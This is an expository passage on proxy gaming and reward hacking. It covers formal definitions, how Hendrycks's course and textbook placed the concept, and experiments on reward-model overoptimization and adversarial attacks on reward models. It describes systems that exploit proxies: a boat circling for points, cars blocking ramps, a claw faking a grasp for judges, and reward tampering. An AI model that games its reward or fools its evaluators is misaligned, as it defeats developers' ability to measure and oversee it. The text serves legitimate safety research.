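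Proxy gaming, as the agenda describes it, covers the adversarial effect and much of the extremal and causal effects. The CoastRunners case was probably extremal. Points and progress go together when people are trying to win the race, but circling in the lagoon is far from how those people play. For reward models, the classification can change as systems improve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* uses "adversarial" only for a policy that actively manipulates the proxy, and it judged the models of 2022 too weak to do this. It cautioned that the trends it measured might break down once models became capable of it.

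Researchers also disagree about whether Goodhart's law includes reward hacking or the reverse. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking, while later theoretical work often treats reward hacking as a special case of the law. The 2016 paper applies the law only to correlations that break under optimization, so a robot that closes its eyes or corrupts its reward falls under the other sources. Manheim and Garrabrant also count direct manipulation of a measure, so their version of the law includes those cases.

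### Hackable pairs of rewards

Several of these works mention that definitions in words make it hard to separate gaming from a welcome surprise. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with its 37th move in a game against the champion Lee Sedol, and the move proved pivotal. Like the flipped Lego block, the move was unexpected, but nobody calls it gaming, because it served the goal of winning. Krakovna and colleagues place the two on a spectrum and admit that they have no objective way to tell a desirable surprise from an undesirable one. Formal definitions avoid this difficulty by assuming a true reward that captures exactly what the designers want and comparing the proxy with it.

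Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, offered the first such definition. Let J₁(π) and J₂(π) be the expected totals that policy π earns under two reward functions. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to some set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

Changing from π to π′ then raises the first total and lowers the second. If the set allows no such change, the pair is unhackable, meaning that improving the policy by one measure can never make it worse by the other.

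Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The owner values each clean room at 1 point. If the proxy rewards only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher on the proxy than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less to the owner (1 against 2). If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, the pair is unhackable, provided that the robot always makes a definite choice of rooms. This is because the one missing room is never worth more than a room the proxy counts.

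However, the second proxy fails if the robot may act at random. Suppose the robot always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. On average, it earns 0.5 on the proxy, and its work is worth 1.5 to the owner. If it switches to cleaning only the attic, the proxy rises to 1 and the value to the owner falls to 1.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general situation. If the set contains every possible policy, including random ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if one of them is trivial, meaning that it gives all policies the same total, or the two are equivalent, meaning that they rank all policies in the same order. The paper's abstract mentions only the trivial case, but the theorem allows both. A useful proxy is therefore unhackable only if it ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

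A policy's total reward is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, with weights set by the reward function. Each reward function therefore defines a direction of improvement in the space of these counts. Unless the proxy and the true reward define the same direction, some small step in that space raises one and lowers the other. If the available policies fill even a small region of the space, two of them differ by such a step. This remains true when only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy are considered, or only policies that are nearly free of randomness.

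If the set of policies is finite, as it is when the robot must make definite choices, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with at least one other that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it. Skalse and colleagues conclude that to prevent reward hacking, developers must limit the available policies, limit the amount of optimization, or stop optimizing rewards altogether. They recommend that developers who train a policy on a learned reward do so in a controlled setting and check the policy before releasing it.

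The definition covers many cases that nobody would call gaming. It requires only that a bad change of policy exists, however unlikely training is to make that change. It is also symmetrical, so it counts policies that score badly on the proxy but greatly advance the goal. Skalse and colleagues remark that an agent is very unlikely to solve climate change while learning to wash dishes. They call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable pair will not necessarily be hacked. The theorem shows why nearly all proxies leave room for gaming, but a developer cannot use it to predict which ones a system will game.

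### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) sought a definition of reward hacking closer to what developers mean by the term. They wanted it to exclude rewards that were never reasonable proxies, since an agent that maximizes the negative of the true reward will do terribly without hacking anything. They also wanted it to specify how bad the outcome has to be, because a system that produces mediocre answers has not necessarily hacked its reward.

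They meet both requirements with a base policy, which represents ordinary behaviour before optimization. It might be a model of how people drive or a language model that developers have not yet trained against a reward model. A reward counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs if a policy π optimized for the proxy does worse than the base policy by the true reward R, that is, if

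J(π, R) < J(π_base, R).

One of their test cases is a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. The true reward falls as total commuting time rises, and the proxy is average speed. In ordinary driving, commuting time falls as average speed rises. But self-driving cars trained to maximize average speed learned to block the ramps onto the motorway. This raised the average because traffic already on the motorway moved freely, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely. The true reward became about 25 times as bad as under the base policy.

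The same pattern appeared in the other four settings: a pandemic simulator, an insulin controller for simulated patients with diabetes, a language model trained on a learned reward, and a version of the tomato world. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, but unrestrained optimization reduced the true reward below its starting level. Because nobody has the true reward for a good answer, the language-model test used a larger reward model in its place, but Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimization could hack the larger model too.

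The cleaning robot shows how this definition differs from the one about pairs. Suppose the base policy cleans each room with probability one half, which is worth 1.5 to the owner on average. Optimizing the proxy for the attic and the bedroom yields at least 2, so no reward hacking occurs, although the same pair is hackable once random policies are allowed. Optimizing the proxy for the attic alone may yield only 1, which counts as reward hacking because it is less than the base policy's 1.5.

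But whether a robot counts as a reward hacker depends on the base policy. If the base policy cleans each room nine times in ten, its work is worth 2.7, and a robot that cleans only the attic and the bedroom becomes a reward hacker without changing its behaviour. This is reasonable when a developer starts from a working system and wants to know whether training improved it. It is less helpful for a new task, where any choice of reference may be arbitrary. A system could also exploit its proxy in one part of a task but gain enough elsewhere to finish above the reference. The definition would then miss an exploit that the designers would want to know about.

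Proxy gaming is closer to Laidlaw and colleagues' definition of reward hacking than to the pairwise notion, because it concerns what an optimizer does rather than what some policy could do. However, proxy gaming has no exact threshold, and it requires the high score to come from the gap between proxy and goal.

### How the terms apply to four cases

The definitions classify most examples from trained systems the same way but differ on edge cases. The table shows how each case is usually classified under each term. The Goodhart labels are approximate because one event can combine several effects.

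| Case | Proxy gaming | Reward hacking | Specification gaming | Goodhart effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent exploits a hand-written game score | Yes | Yes | Yes | Usually extremal |
| A system exploits errors in a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Regressional, extremal or causal; adversarial if the system actively manipulates the model |
| An agent tampers with its reward signal | Unclear | Yes, in most definitions | Yes | Causal or adversarial |
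| People game a bounty | Yes | Not usually | Yes, in the broad sense | Adversarial |

Tampering is the hardest case to classify as proxy gaming. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a bug in some versions of Super Mario that lets a player run arbitrary code within the game. A capable agent could in principle use the bug to give itself a higher score. It would be overwriting the score rather than exploiting a gap between scoring points and playing well. This fits poorly with the agenda's description of optimizers that find holes in proxies and errors in learned proxies. Still, the recorded score is also a proxy, and the agent would have raised it at the expense of the goal.

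Skalse and colleagues count tampering as a special case of reward hacking and doubt that there is a sharp line between tampering and gaming. If the description of the situation includes the state of the computer that holds the score, a reward function could penalize tampering like any other behaviour, so an agent that tampers has exploited a flaw in that function. Everitt and colleagues keep the two apart because they want designs that give an agent no incentive to influence its own reward process, however capable it becomes, and a better reward function would not ensure that.

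The bounty is hard to call "reward hacking" because the breeders were not a trained system and had goals of their own. The definition in *Specification gaming* fits them, as it fits the student who copies homework. Skalse and colleagues also begin with an institutional example, universities that reject their best applicants to look more selective, but they use "reward hacking" only for such failures in reinforcement learning.

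### What the agenda's term adds and what it blurs

Few parts of the agenda's concept were new. The 2016 account of reward hacking already included learned proxies, the 2020 account of specification gaming included human examples, and Goodhart was writing about monetary policy. The agenda brought these together under a name that does not include the word "reward". This is useful because a proxy can be gamed without any training. A developer might have a language model write a thousand answers and publish the one that a reward model scores highest. This doesn't train the language model, but it can still favour an answer that scores well because of an error in the reward model.

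The term "proxy gaming" also draws attention to whoever exploits the proxy, whom Hendrycks and colleagues call "optimizers and adversaries". "Reward misspecification" would cover many of the same failures but would direct a reader towards writing a better reward rather than defending the existing one.

The term "proxy gaming" makes it hard to tell optimizers from adversaries. The difference matters because a search engine's operator can ban a spammer who games its ranking, but developers cannot ban the training algorithm that their reward model is meant to guide. On a generous reading, the term also covers tampering, which needs different defences from gaming.

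The word "proxy" can also mislead because it can describe a different problem, goal misgeneralization, in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal (DeepMind, 2022). The system may have learned to pursue something that merely accompanied success during training, which people might naturally call a proxy. This can happen even when the specification is correct and the designers' measure has no flaw to exploit. The agenda discusses a similar failure under robustness, using the example of a digital assistant that knows how to book flights but books one to the wrong destination.

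### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Recent technical writing still uses "reward hacking" as the main name and "proxy" as part of the explanation. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, uses the heading "Reward hacking and specification gaming". It defines reward hacking as exploiting a loophole in the reward function instead of solving the intended task, and a caption calls this "proxy-objective exploitation". Its examples include a drone that earns reward for coverage by hovering near users while its battery runs dangerously low, and a language model that writes long explanations because its reward model associates length with quality. It advises developers to record real measures of the task separately from the training reward, so they can notice when the two diverge.

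Papers differ in how they formally define reward hacking. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* uses the definition from Skalse and colleagues, under which a reward function is hackable when optimizing it can decrease the true reward. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts the definition of Laidlaw and colleagues, which it describes as less strict, and uses it to prove that under certain conditions a repaired proxy is not hackable. Two papers can therefore mean different things by "reward hacking", even when both write about proxies and true rewards. The 2022 NeurIPS version of the paper by Skalse and colleagues also uses two names for the behaviour. Its title is *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, but its text says "reward hacking".

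## Where did later courses and textbooks put proxy gaming?

After 2021 Hendrycks wrote or co-wrote several surveys, a course and a textbook on the same subject, and none of them puts proxy gaming under a heading called alignment. *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022), which he wrote with Thomas Woodside, has no area for it. The *Schedule* of his course, Introduction to ML Safety, lists it under monitoring. It was his first topic under robustness in *Surveying Safety Research Directions*, a talk he gave to researchers in February 2023. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) puts it under "rogue AIs", and his textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2025), covers it in two places.

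| Date | Text | Where proxy gaming appears | What comes under alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2021 | Hendrycks and colleagues | Alignment, beside value clarification | Five problems, including value learning |
| 2022 | *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* | Among "possible additional areas" | Power-averseness, honesty, moral decision-making, automated moral philosophy |
| 2022–2023 | Introduction to ML Safety | Monitoring, and again among existential hazards | Honest models, power aversion, machine ethics |
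| February 2023 | *Surveying Safety Research Directions* | Robustness, and again under anomaly detection | Honesty, machine ethics, limits on power |
| June 2023 | *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* | Rogue AIs | No section of that name |
| 2025 | *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | Rogue AIs in chapter 1, robustness in chapter 3 | Deception, power-seeking, techniques of control |

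### The 2022 verdict

*Open Problems in AI X-Risk* was the fifth post in the series on pragmatic AI safety. It covers much of the same ground as the agenda but discusses existential risk openly. Woodside and Hendrycks listed only problems that researchers could study by experiment and work on without making AI systems more capable in general.

They named four directions for alignment research: building models that avoid gaining more power than they need, building models that assert only what they believe to be true, getting models to act on ethical considerations, and getting them to do original moral philosophy. The last of these is what the agenda called value clarification. The agenda had grouped value clarification with proxy gaming as the two problems of brittle objectives, but only value clarification stayed under alignment when proxy gaming was moved elsewhere.

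Woodside and Hendrycks put proxy gaming in a short list of possible additional areas at the end, and judged it "not clearly an area in its own right". They wrote that, for the time being, it looked like adversarial robustness, anomaly detection and the detection of emergent functions, applied to sequential decision problems. In such problems, each action changes the situation in which the agent takes the next one, as in a boat race. An emergent function is an ability that appears unexpectedly as a system grows, and skill at gaming a proxy can be one.

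They seem to have reasoned that a research area needs its own methods, and that proxy gaming could borrow all of its methods from elsewhere. They allowed that a distinct area might emerge later. In the same post, they described sequential decision making as less developed than other parts of machine learning, so 2022 would have been early to found a field on it.

They did not apply this test strictly. Trojans are hidden functions that make a model misbehave when it meets a secret trigger. They have their own area in the post, although finding them also means detecting hidden functions. Trojan research had benchmarks by then, and proxy gaming had few. But transparency research also got its own area, even though the post lists its lack of metrics among the criticisms of it.

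The verdict also depends on the post's definition of robustness, which is narrower than the agenda's because it covers only hazards "from sources other than the model itself". The agenda's two-network argument fits this definition, because a separate policy attacks the reward model. CoastRunners, the agenda's best-known example, does not fit, because no model did the scoring. The post's definitions make the boat an alignment failure, in which a model pursues the wrong goal. But the example has no obvious place under alignment either, because none of the four alignment directions would have helped anyone write a better score for a boat race.

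The alignment part of the post still discusses proxies. Woodside and Hendrycks recommend work on moral decision-making and automated moral philosophy partly because both help to avoid "proxy misspecification". They also want models of human values that optimizers cannot exploit. One of their suggestions is a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories vote on a decision, because a combination of theories would be harder to game than a single one. In effect, they kept choosing a proxy under alignment and moved most of the work of defending it to robustness and monitoring.

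Woodside and Hendrycks's rule against raising capabilities may have contributed to the split. The obvious way to improve a reward model is to collect more of people's preferences about a task, such as which of two summaries is better. The two objected that people prefer smarter models, so training on such preferences also makes models more capable. They favoured modelling longer-lasting values such as wellbeing and impartiality. Their rule therefore excluded much of the everyday work on better proxies. Defending an existing proxy easily complied with it, since adversarial training at the time tended to make image classifiers less accurate.

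### Proxy gaming in Introduction to ML Safety

The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, ran Introduction to ML Safety for people who already knew some deep learning. Students in its ML Safety Scholars programme tried out the material in summer 2022. Later versions lasted eight weeks at about five hours a week, according to *Skill up in ML for AI safety with the Intro to ML Safety*. They included readings, recorded lectures, coding assignments and a weekly discussion led by a teaching assistant. *Intro to ML Safety (Spring 2023)* gives the dates of one run as 20 February to 21 April. For a run from 12 June to 14 August, *Intro to ML Safety virtual program* recommended the course to people with machine-learning backgrounds who wanted careers in empirical safety research. Anyone could follow the lectures online without enrolling.

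Proxy gaming comes up in lecture 12 of the *Schedule*, "Detecting Emergent Behavior", the last lecture on monitoring. That lecture also covers emergent capabilities, Goodhart's law and instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to seek the same means, such as resources or their own survival. The lecture on adversarial robustness, six places earlier, covers "optimization pressure" but does not list proxy gaming. Value learning and value clarification are still under alignment, as parts of the lecture on machine ethics.

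The lecture starts from the observation that a model's abilities can jump as it gets larger or trains for longer. Goodhart's law gives a reason to expect that some of the new abilities will exploit a badly specified objective. In his 2023 talk, Hendrycks gave a traffic-control example in which a small model rewarded for average speed behaved as intended, but a larger one began to game the measure. If gaming can appear this abruptly, it makes sense to teach it alongside other surprises that operators should watch for.

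The detection method taught in the course compares the policy developers have trained on the proxy with a trusted policy, which they have reason to think behaves acceptably. The more the two policies' behavior differs, the stronger the suspicion that the policy trained on the proxy is gaming it.

Proxy gaming comes up again in lecture 20, "Possible Existential Hazards", along with weaponization, persuasive AI and the treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough that it no longer needs to. By then the course has moved from research methods to how AI might cause a permanent catastrophe.

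### A participant's objections

One participant, an oil and gas engineer with no work experience in machine learning, published a detailed review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*. Woodside, who had helped create parts of the course, added replies to the text. The review is one person's opinion, and the engineer warned that it might reflect ignorance of the field more than anything else, but several of its objections concern where the course placed proxy gaming.

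The engineer found the idea of detecting proxy gaming strange, because a model that games its proxy is doing exactly what its developers told it to do. The fault must then lie in the goal they gave it, and a detector would just measure how well they had specified that goal. Woodside answered with an example of two proxies, an expensive one, such as asking a large group of people what they think, and a cheap one, such as a reward model. A tool that could detect when the two had diverged, without using the expensive one, would help a lot.

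If 100 people each spend five minutes on an answer, that answer takes more than eight hours of work, and a training run may produce a million answers. The engineer was right that an alarm would reveal a badly specified goal. Developers usually discover such a goal only when something goes wrong, and with an alarm they would find out sooner. Woodside's reply justifies the detector, but it doesn't show that proxy gaming is itself a monitoring problem.

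The boundary between robustness and alignment also puzzled the engineer, who asked how a model could still be misaligned if its goals carried over reliably from training to use. The only explanation the engineer could think of was that the training goals were wrong to begin with, which describes CoastRunners quite well. The real issue would then be how to set goals.

The review also proposes a different starting point for the course, with a "misaligned proxy goal" as the central hazard of machine-learning safety. Its examples include the boat race and an agent that learned to run to the corner of a maze because the cheese had always been there in training, although the maze is a case of goal misgeneralization. The proposal would have made proxies the subject of the course, whereas in the actual syllabus they are one topic of a single monitoring lecture and then an item in a list of hazards.

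### Robustness for researchers, rogue AIs for the public

Hendrycks gave his talk on 26 February 2023, six days after the spring run of the course began, but he discussed proxy gaming first among the technical problems, under robustness. He repeated the agenda's two-network argument and described a policy trained against a proxy as "functionally adversarial" to it. He called the problem "pretty related to robustness", which is a fairly weak claim that it belongs there. He returned to proxy gaming under anomaly detection and presented two alternatives, reducing the proxy's weaknesses or catching the gaming as early as possible.

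He described the talk as largely an invitation to work on empirical problems that people could study right away, and mentioned benchmarks for proxy gaming that his group was building. He had less to offer on alignment, which he called "a much more inchoate area" with few papers. He complained that people used the word in several senses. Some meant getting systems to satisfy stated preferences, which he thought could amount to serving a company's business goals. Others used it as a new name for AI safety in general. He preferred "intent alignment", which means getting systems to try to satisfy our preferences.

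By that definition, which Hendrycks prefers, an agent that circles a lagoon for points is misaligned because it is not trying to do what its designers wanted. He could therefore have put proxy gaming under alignment, but he put it where his audience would find experiments to run.

In June 2023, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside published *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* for a wide audience. It divides the risks by cause into malicious use (intentional), an AI race (environmental), accidents in organisations (accidental) and rogue AIs (internal). Rogue AIs are systems that pursue goals against people's interests, and proxy gaming is the first topic in that category, before goal drift, power-seeking and deception. This is the closest of the later placements to the agenda's, because an internal cause is much the same as an inherent model hazard. The suggested research also follows the agenda,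 including making the models that supervise other systems adversarially robust and detecting when a system may be gaming them.

The word "rogue" suggests a system out of control, which suits some of the examples better than others. It is hard to apply to the software that American health-care providers used to find patients who needed extra care. The software used recent health-care costs as one sign of a patient's risk. Because less money is spent on black patients than on white patients with the same needs, it rated some black patients as no more at risk than considerably healthier white patients. It identified fewer than half as many black patients for extra care as it should have. The harm was serious, but nothing in the overview suggests that the software searched for a loophole, so this is a clearer example of a badly chosen proxy than of a gamed one.

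### Two places in one textbook

The first chapter of Hendrycks's textbook has the same title and division of risks as the overview, so proxy gaming appears there under rogue AIs. The third chapter, on making individual systems safe, uses the agenda's four areas and puts proxy gaming under robustness, just before adversarial examples. Hendrycks explains this order by saying that both exploit the gap between a proxy and the goal it stands for.

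Adversarial attacks and proxy gaming differ in the details. Attackers have traditionally used variants of gradient descent to make a neural network fail at its task. In proxy gaming, the optimizer, typically a person or an AI agent, tries to score as high as possible on a proxy that need not be a neural network. Hendrycks thinks the two are becoming more alike as AI agents take over the search for adversarial examples and neural networks take over as proxies.

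A worked example in the chapter shows how much an attacker can gain from small changes. A simple classifier multiplies each of ten input numbers by a weight of 1 or −1 and adds up the results to get a total z. The probability it gives to class A is

p = eᶻ / (1 + eᶻ).

For the original input, z is −3, so p is about 5 percent. The attacker may change each number by up to 0.5. Changing all ten in the direction that raises z adds 10 × 0.5, or 5, which brings z to 2 and p to about 88 percent. Changing only one number would move z by just 0.5. The example is about classifiers, but it also applies to a learned proxy. An optimizer that controls many features of its output can combine many small errors in the proxy without having to find a single enormous one.

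Most of the chapter's material on proxies, however, has little to do with attacks on neural networks. Hendrycks sorts the defects of proxies into structural errors, limits to supervision and lack of adaptivity. His example of a structural error is a company that wants long-term profit but asks its sales department for quarterly sales. Its salespeople end up making short, useless calls because their calls are counted. To illustrate the limits to supervision, he describes a simulated claw that human judges trained to grasp a ball. The judges saw only video clips, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the ball so that it appeared to have grasped it. A proxy lacks adaptivity if it stays the same while people learn to game it. School tests can be an example, and raising the pass mark only starts the process again.

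Hendrycks uses "robustness" more broadly than the 2022 post did, to mean how well a proxy keeps tracking its goal as optimization pressure rises. That pressure depends on the optimizer's ability, incentives and time. He treats this kind of robustness as a matter of degree. Adversarial training would not fix a proxy such as a count of sales calls, so cases like this belong under robustness only in the wider sense. CoastRunners, which had no good place in the 2022 scheme, is one of the main examples.

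The textbook's website follows the same arrangement. The introduction to its *Robustness* page mentions adversarial examples, Trojans and other attacks, but the page's three review questions are about inaccurate proxies, Goodhart's law and the danger of relying on AI systems to evaluate each other.

### Alignment and control

Some versions of the course material changed the name of the alignment area. The ML Safety website, which does not list proxy gaming under any area, describes reducing inherent system hazards as "Alignment". An undated description of the course, *Introduction to ML Safety*, contains nearly the same sentence with "Control" instead of "Alignment". The *Schedule* and the announcement for the June to August run both keep "alignment".

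The textbook reorganizes the subject as well as relabeling it. Hendrycks keeps the heading "Alignment" but divides the subject into control, which means influencing what a system tends to do, and machine ethics, which means making those tendencies good for other people and society. The third chapter deals mainly with control, and machine ethics has its own chapter later. An online summary, *Single Agent Safety*, accordingly refers to monitoring, robustness and control. The complaint in the 2023 talk about the many meanings of "alignment" may explain the use of "control", although none of these texts gives that reason.

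Proxy gaming was already outside the area when the area was renamed. The renaming makes its return less likely, because control in this sense covers deception and power-seeking, while questions about which goals to give a system belong to machine ethics.

### The same material in other courses

Many other courses divide the subject into outer and inner alignment. Outer alignment is about whether the objective developers write down matches what they want, and inner alignment is about whether the trained system pursues that objective. MAIA's *AI Safety Fundamentals* (2026), the summer curriculum of an eight-week reading group at MIT, spends a week on each. The outer alignment week covers reward misspecification, specification gaming and training from human feedback, and the inner alignment week covers deception, goal misgeneralization and reward tampering.

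The summary of that curriculum does not use the term "proxy gaming", but the curriculum covers the idea. According to *Week 2*, an MIT course page on outer alignment, students should learn to distinguish intended goals from the proxy objectives used in training, and to describe specification gaming and reward hacking. The core readings start with DeepMind's 2020 essay on specification gaming and do not include the agenda. The subject this curriculum shares with Hendrycks's courses therefore seems to have an older source, and there is no sign that the MIT organisers took it from him.

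Dividing alignment into outer and inner sorts failures by their cause, as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* did in 2016, so students learn about proxy gaming as the result of a wrong objective. The summer curriculum has no week on adversarial robustness, and it covers monitoring later, in a week on control and oversight. Students at MIT are therefore likely to ask how the objective should have been written, whereas students of Introduction to ML Safety learn to ask how an operator would notice the problem.

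This scheme also has an awkward case, reward tampering. MAIA puts it under inner alignment, but an agent that overwrites its recorded score may be faithfully pursuing the stated objective, which would make this a failure of outer alignment.

### An unstable category or different purposes?

The moves could mean that proxy gaming was never a stable category. In the same week, Hendrycks placed it under monitoring in a course and under robustness in a talk. His textbook puts it under two headings. His definition of robustness also changed between 2022 and the textbook, and whether CoastRunners counted depended on the definition.

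The other possibility is that each text sorted the same problem for a different purpose. The 2022 post lists areas that researchers could enter, the overview explains to the public where catastrophes might come from, and the third chapter of the textbook groups problems by how they work. This explanation is better supported, because the description of the problem hardly changed. The texts describe an optimizer that exploits the gap between a proxy and a goal, and they propose sturdier proxies and better detection as remedies. If the concept had been unstable, the description would probably have changed along with the heading.

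Purpose does not fully explain the placement, though. The course and the talk were both meant to draw machine-learning researchers into safety work, yet they put proxy gaming under different main headings. The most likely reason is that the remedy has two parts, and a lecturer who has to choose one place for the problem can start with either. Hendrycks mentioned both parts in his talk.

Purpose is only part of the reason alignment dropped out as a heading. What it covered had also changed since 2021. In the post, the course and the talk, alignment research is mostly about dispositions a model should have, such as honesty, reluctance to gain power and regard for ethics. A gamed proxy is a fault outside the policy, and it can mislead a policy that has none of the bad dispositions those researchers worry about.

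## Does making the proxy more robust stop it from being gamed?

Making a reward model more robust delays gaming and makes it less severe, but no method so far has stopped it. In experiments since 2022, more robust reward models have let policies improve for longer before their real performance starts to fall. How much this helps depends on how strongly the policy optimizes the reward. Most of the evidence comes from fairly small language models and from tests that use another model in place of human judgment.

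### A policy in training as an attacker

According to the agenda, robustness should help because an optimizer that searches for high scores will find whatever a scoring network overrates. Today the optimizer is often a language model in training. It writes several answers to a question, a reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If a stretch of nonsense raises the score, training makes similar nonsense more common. Someone attacking an image classifier likewise keeps any change to the image that raises the score of a wrong label.

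In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) describe the policy as an adaptive adversary. They study reward models together with search-ranking models because an attack on either succeeds when a worse text outscores a better one.

Training a policy against a reward model differs from an adversarial attack in two ways. An attacker usually alters one input at a time, while training changes the policy over many steps, so a trick learned on one question can spread to others. Most attacks on images also leave the correct label clear, since a picture of a bus with a few altered pixels still shows a bus. With freely written answers, people may disagree about which of two is better, so there is no agreed label to check the reward model against.

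Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, deal with the missing label by using pairs of answers. An attack succeeds if the reward model and a better judge rank the two answers differently. They tried two older attacks, one that swaps in synonyms and one that rewrites a text in a style such as Shakespearean English. To pass their strict test, an attack had to produce an answer that the reward model scored above average and a much larger model scored near the bottom. Neither older attack passed on any of 128 prompts. A language model they trained to attack the reward model passed every time on held-out prompts.

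Small edits can fool a reward model if an attacker can try enough of them. Tamber and colleagues started from answers already marked as worse and tried 256 edited versions at each step, for up to 512 steps. Simple changes to letters and words made an ordinary reward model with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) score the worse answer above the better one in 93 percent of cases. The same kinds of model looked misleadingly safe when tested with fewer attempts. This task was easier than the one Bukharin and colleagues set, because the answers were bad to begin with, but a policy in training also gets many attempts.

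Ordinary training is still a weaker attack than a deliberate one, because a policy can also raise its score by writing better answers. Bukharin and colleagues trained a policy for three times the length that gave the best results, and its answers passed the strict test on only about 1 percent of held-out prompts. Many were still good, with minor quirks such as too much formatting. A reward model that is easy to attack can therefore still be a useful training target for a while.

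### The gold and proxy experiment

To find out when a reward model stops being useful, researchers need to know how good the policy's answers really are, and collecting enough human judgments is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, Jacob Hilton and the agenda's co-author John Schulman, all at OpenAI, replaced human judges with one large reward model. They treated its scores as the true goal and called them the gold reward.

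The gold model, which had 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The researchers trained smaller reward models, the proxies, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. In the main experiments, the researchers optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters, the policy, against each proxy and then scored its answers with both the proxy and the gold model.

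They used two methods of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a question and the proxy picks the highest-scoring one, but the language model itself does not change. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores serve as rewards for retraining it. To measure how far either method had moved from the starting policy π₀, the researchers used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

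KL = E[log(π(y) / π₀(y))],

where the average runs over answers y from the optimized policy π. It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as π favours answers that π₀ would rarely give. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with natural logarithms.

Under both methods the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

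R(d) = d(a − b·d) for best-of-n sampling and

R(d) = d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning.

The starting policy has a gold score of zero. The researchers fitted the constants a and b separately for each method. They chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers per question, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The second formula probably fails very close to the starting point, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

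The table below uses made-up constants to show how best-of-n sampling behaves. In both results columns, a is 1, but b is 0.25 for the weaker proxy and 0.125 for the more robust one.

| Answers per question (n) | d | Gold gain, b = 0.25 | Gold gain, b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 6 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| About 147 | 2 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| About 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| About 24 million | 4 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

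With the weaker proxy, the gain peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers. Drawing 22,000 answers gives a smaller gain, and at 24 million the gain is zero. In general, the peak comes at d = a/(2b), and its height is a²/(4b). Halving b therefore doubles both the distance to the peak and the gain there, but a peak remains as long as b is above zero.

The fitted values of b fell smoothly as the reward models grew, which Gao, Schulman and Hilton interpret as a steady improvement in robustness. The agenda's remedy, a more robust proxy, therefore moves the peak further away. This may be enough for best-of-n sampling, because drawing 24 million answers to a question is impractical. But in reinforcement learning, a policy can reach a distant peak just by training for longer, because without a penalty its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

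When the researchers replaced the 1.2-billion-parameter policy with one of 6 billion, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores hardly changed. However, they tried only these two sizes, and they warned that results from this artificial setting might not carry over to human judgments, partly because the reward models might resemble one another.

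The design made proxy gaming much easier to study. In his February 2023 talk, Hendrycks recommended it to researchers because a computer can run the whole test. If the proxy score and the gold score diverge, the policy has overoptimized the proxy.

### Larger sets of comparisons

More training data also improves a reward model, but the returns diminish quickly. In the 2022 experiments, reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Beyond that, more data gave higher gold scores, though the researchers found no clean formula for the effect.

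Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They start from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If M is the number of comparisons, K is the largest KL divergence the developer allows, and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given question, they prove that

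gain ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The second term arises because a policy can gain only from answers the comparisons cover. The best of many random draws from a normal distribution exceeds the average by an amount that grows very slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of draws. If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises it by only about 40 percent.

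Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. For each proxy, they recorded the highest gold score that best-of-n sampling reached with up to 8,192 answers. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99 percent of the variation in these peaks, while a straight line in M explained 57 percent. Log M fit almost as well for that proxy, but √log M fit better for the larger ones. They did not retrain a policy, so the result for reinforcement learning is still an extrapolation.

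Developers can also use the bound to set a limit on optimization. The KL budget should grow with the logarithm of the number of relevant comparisons. A smaller budget leaves some of what the reward model has learned unused, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

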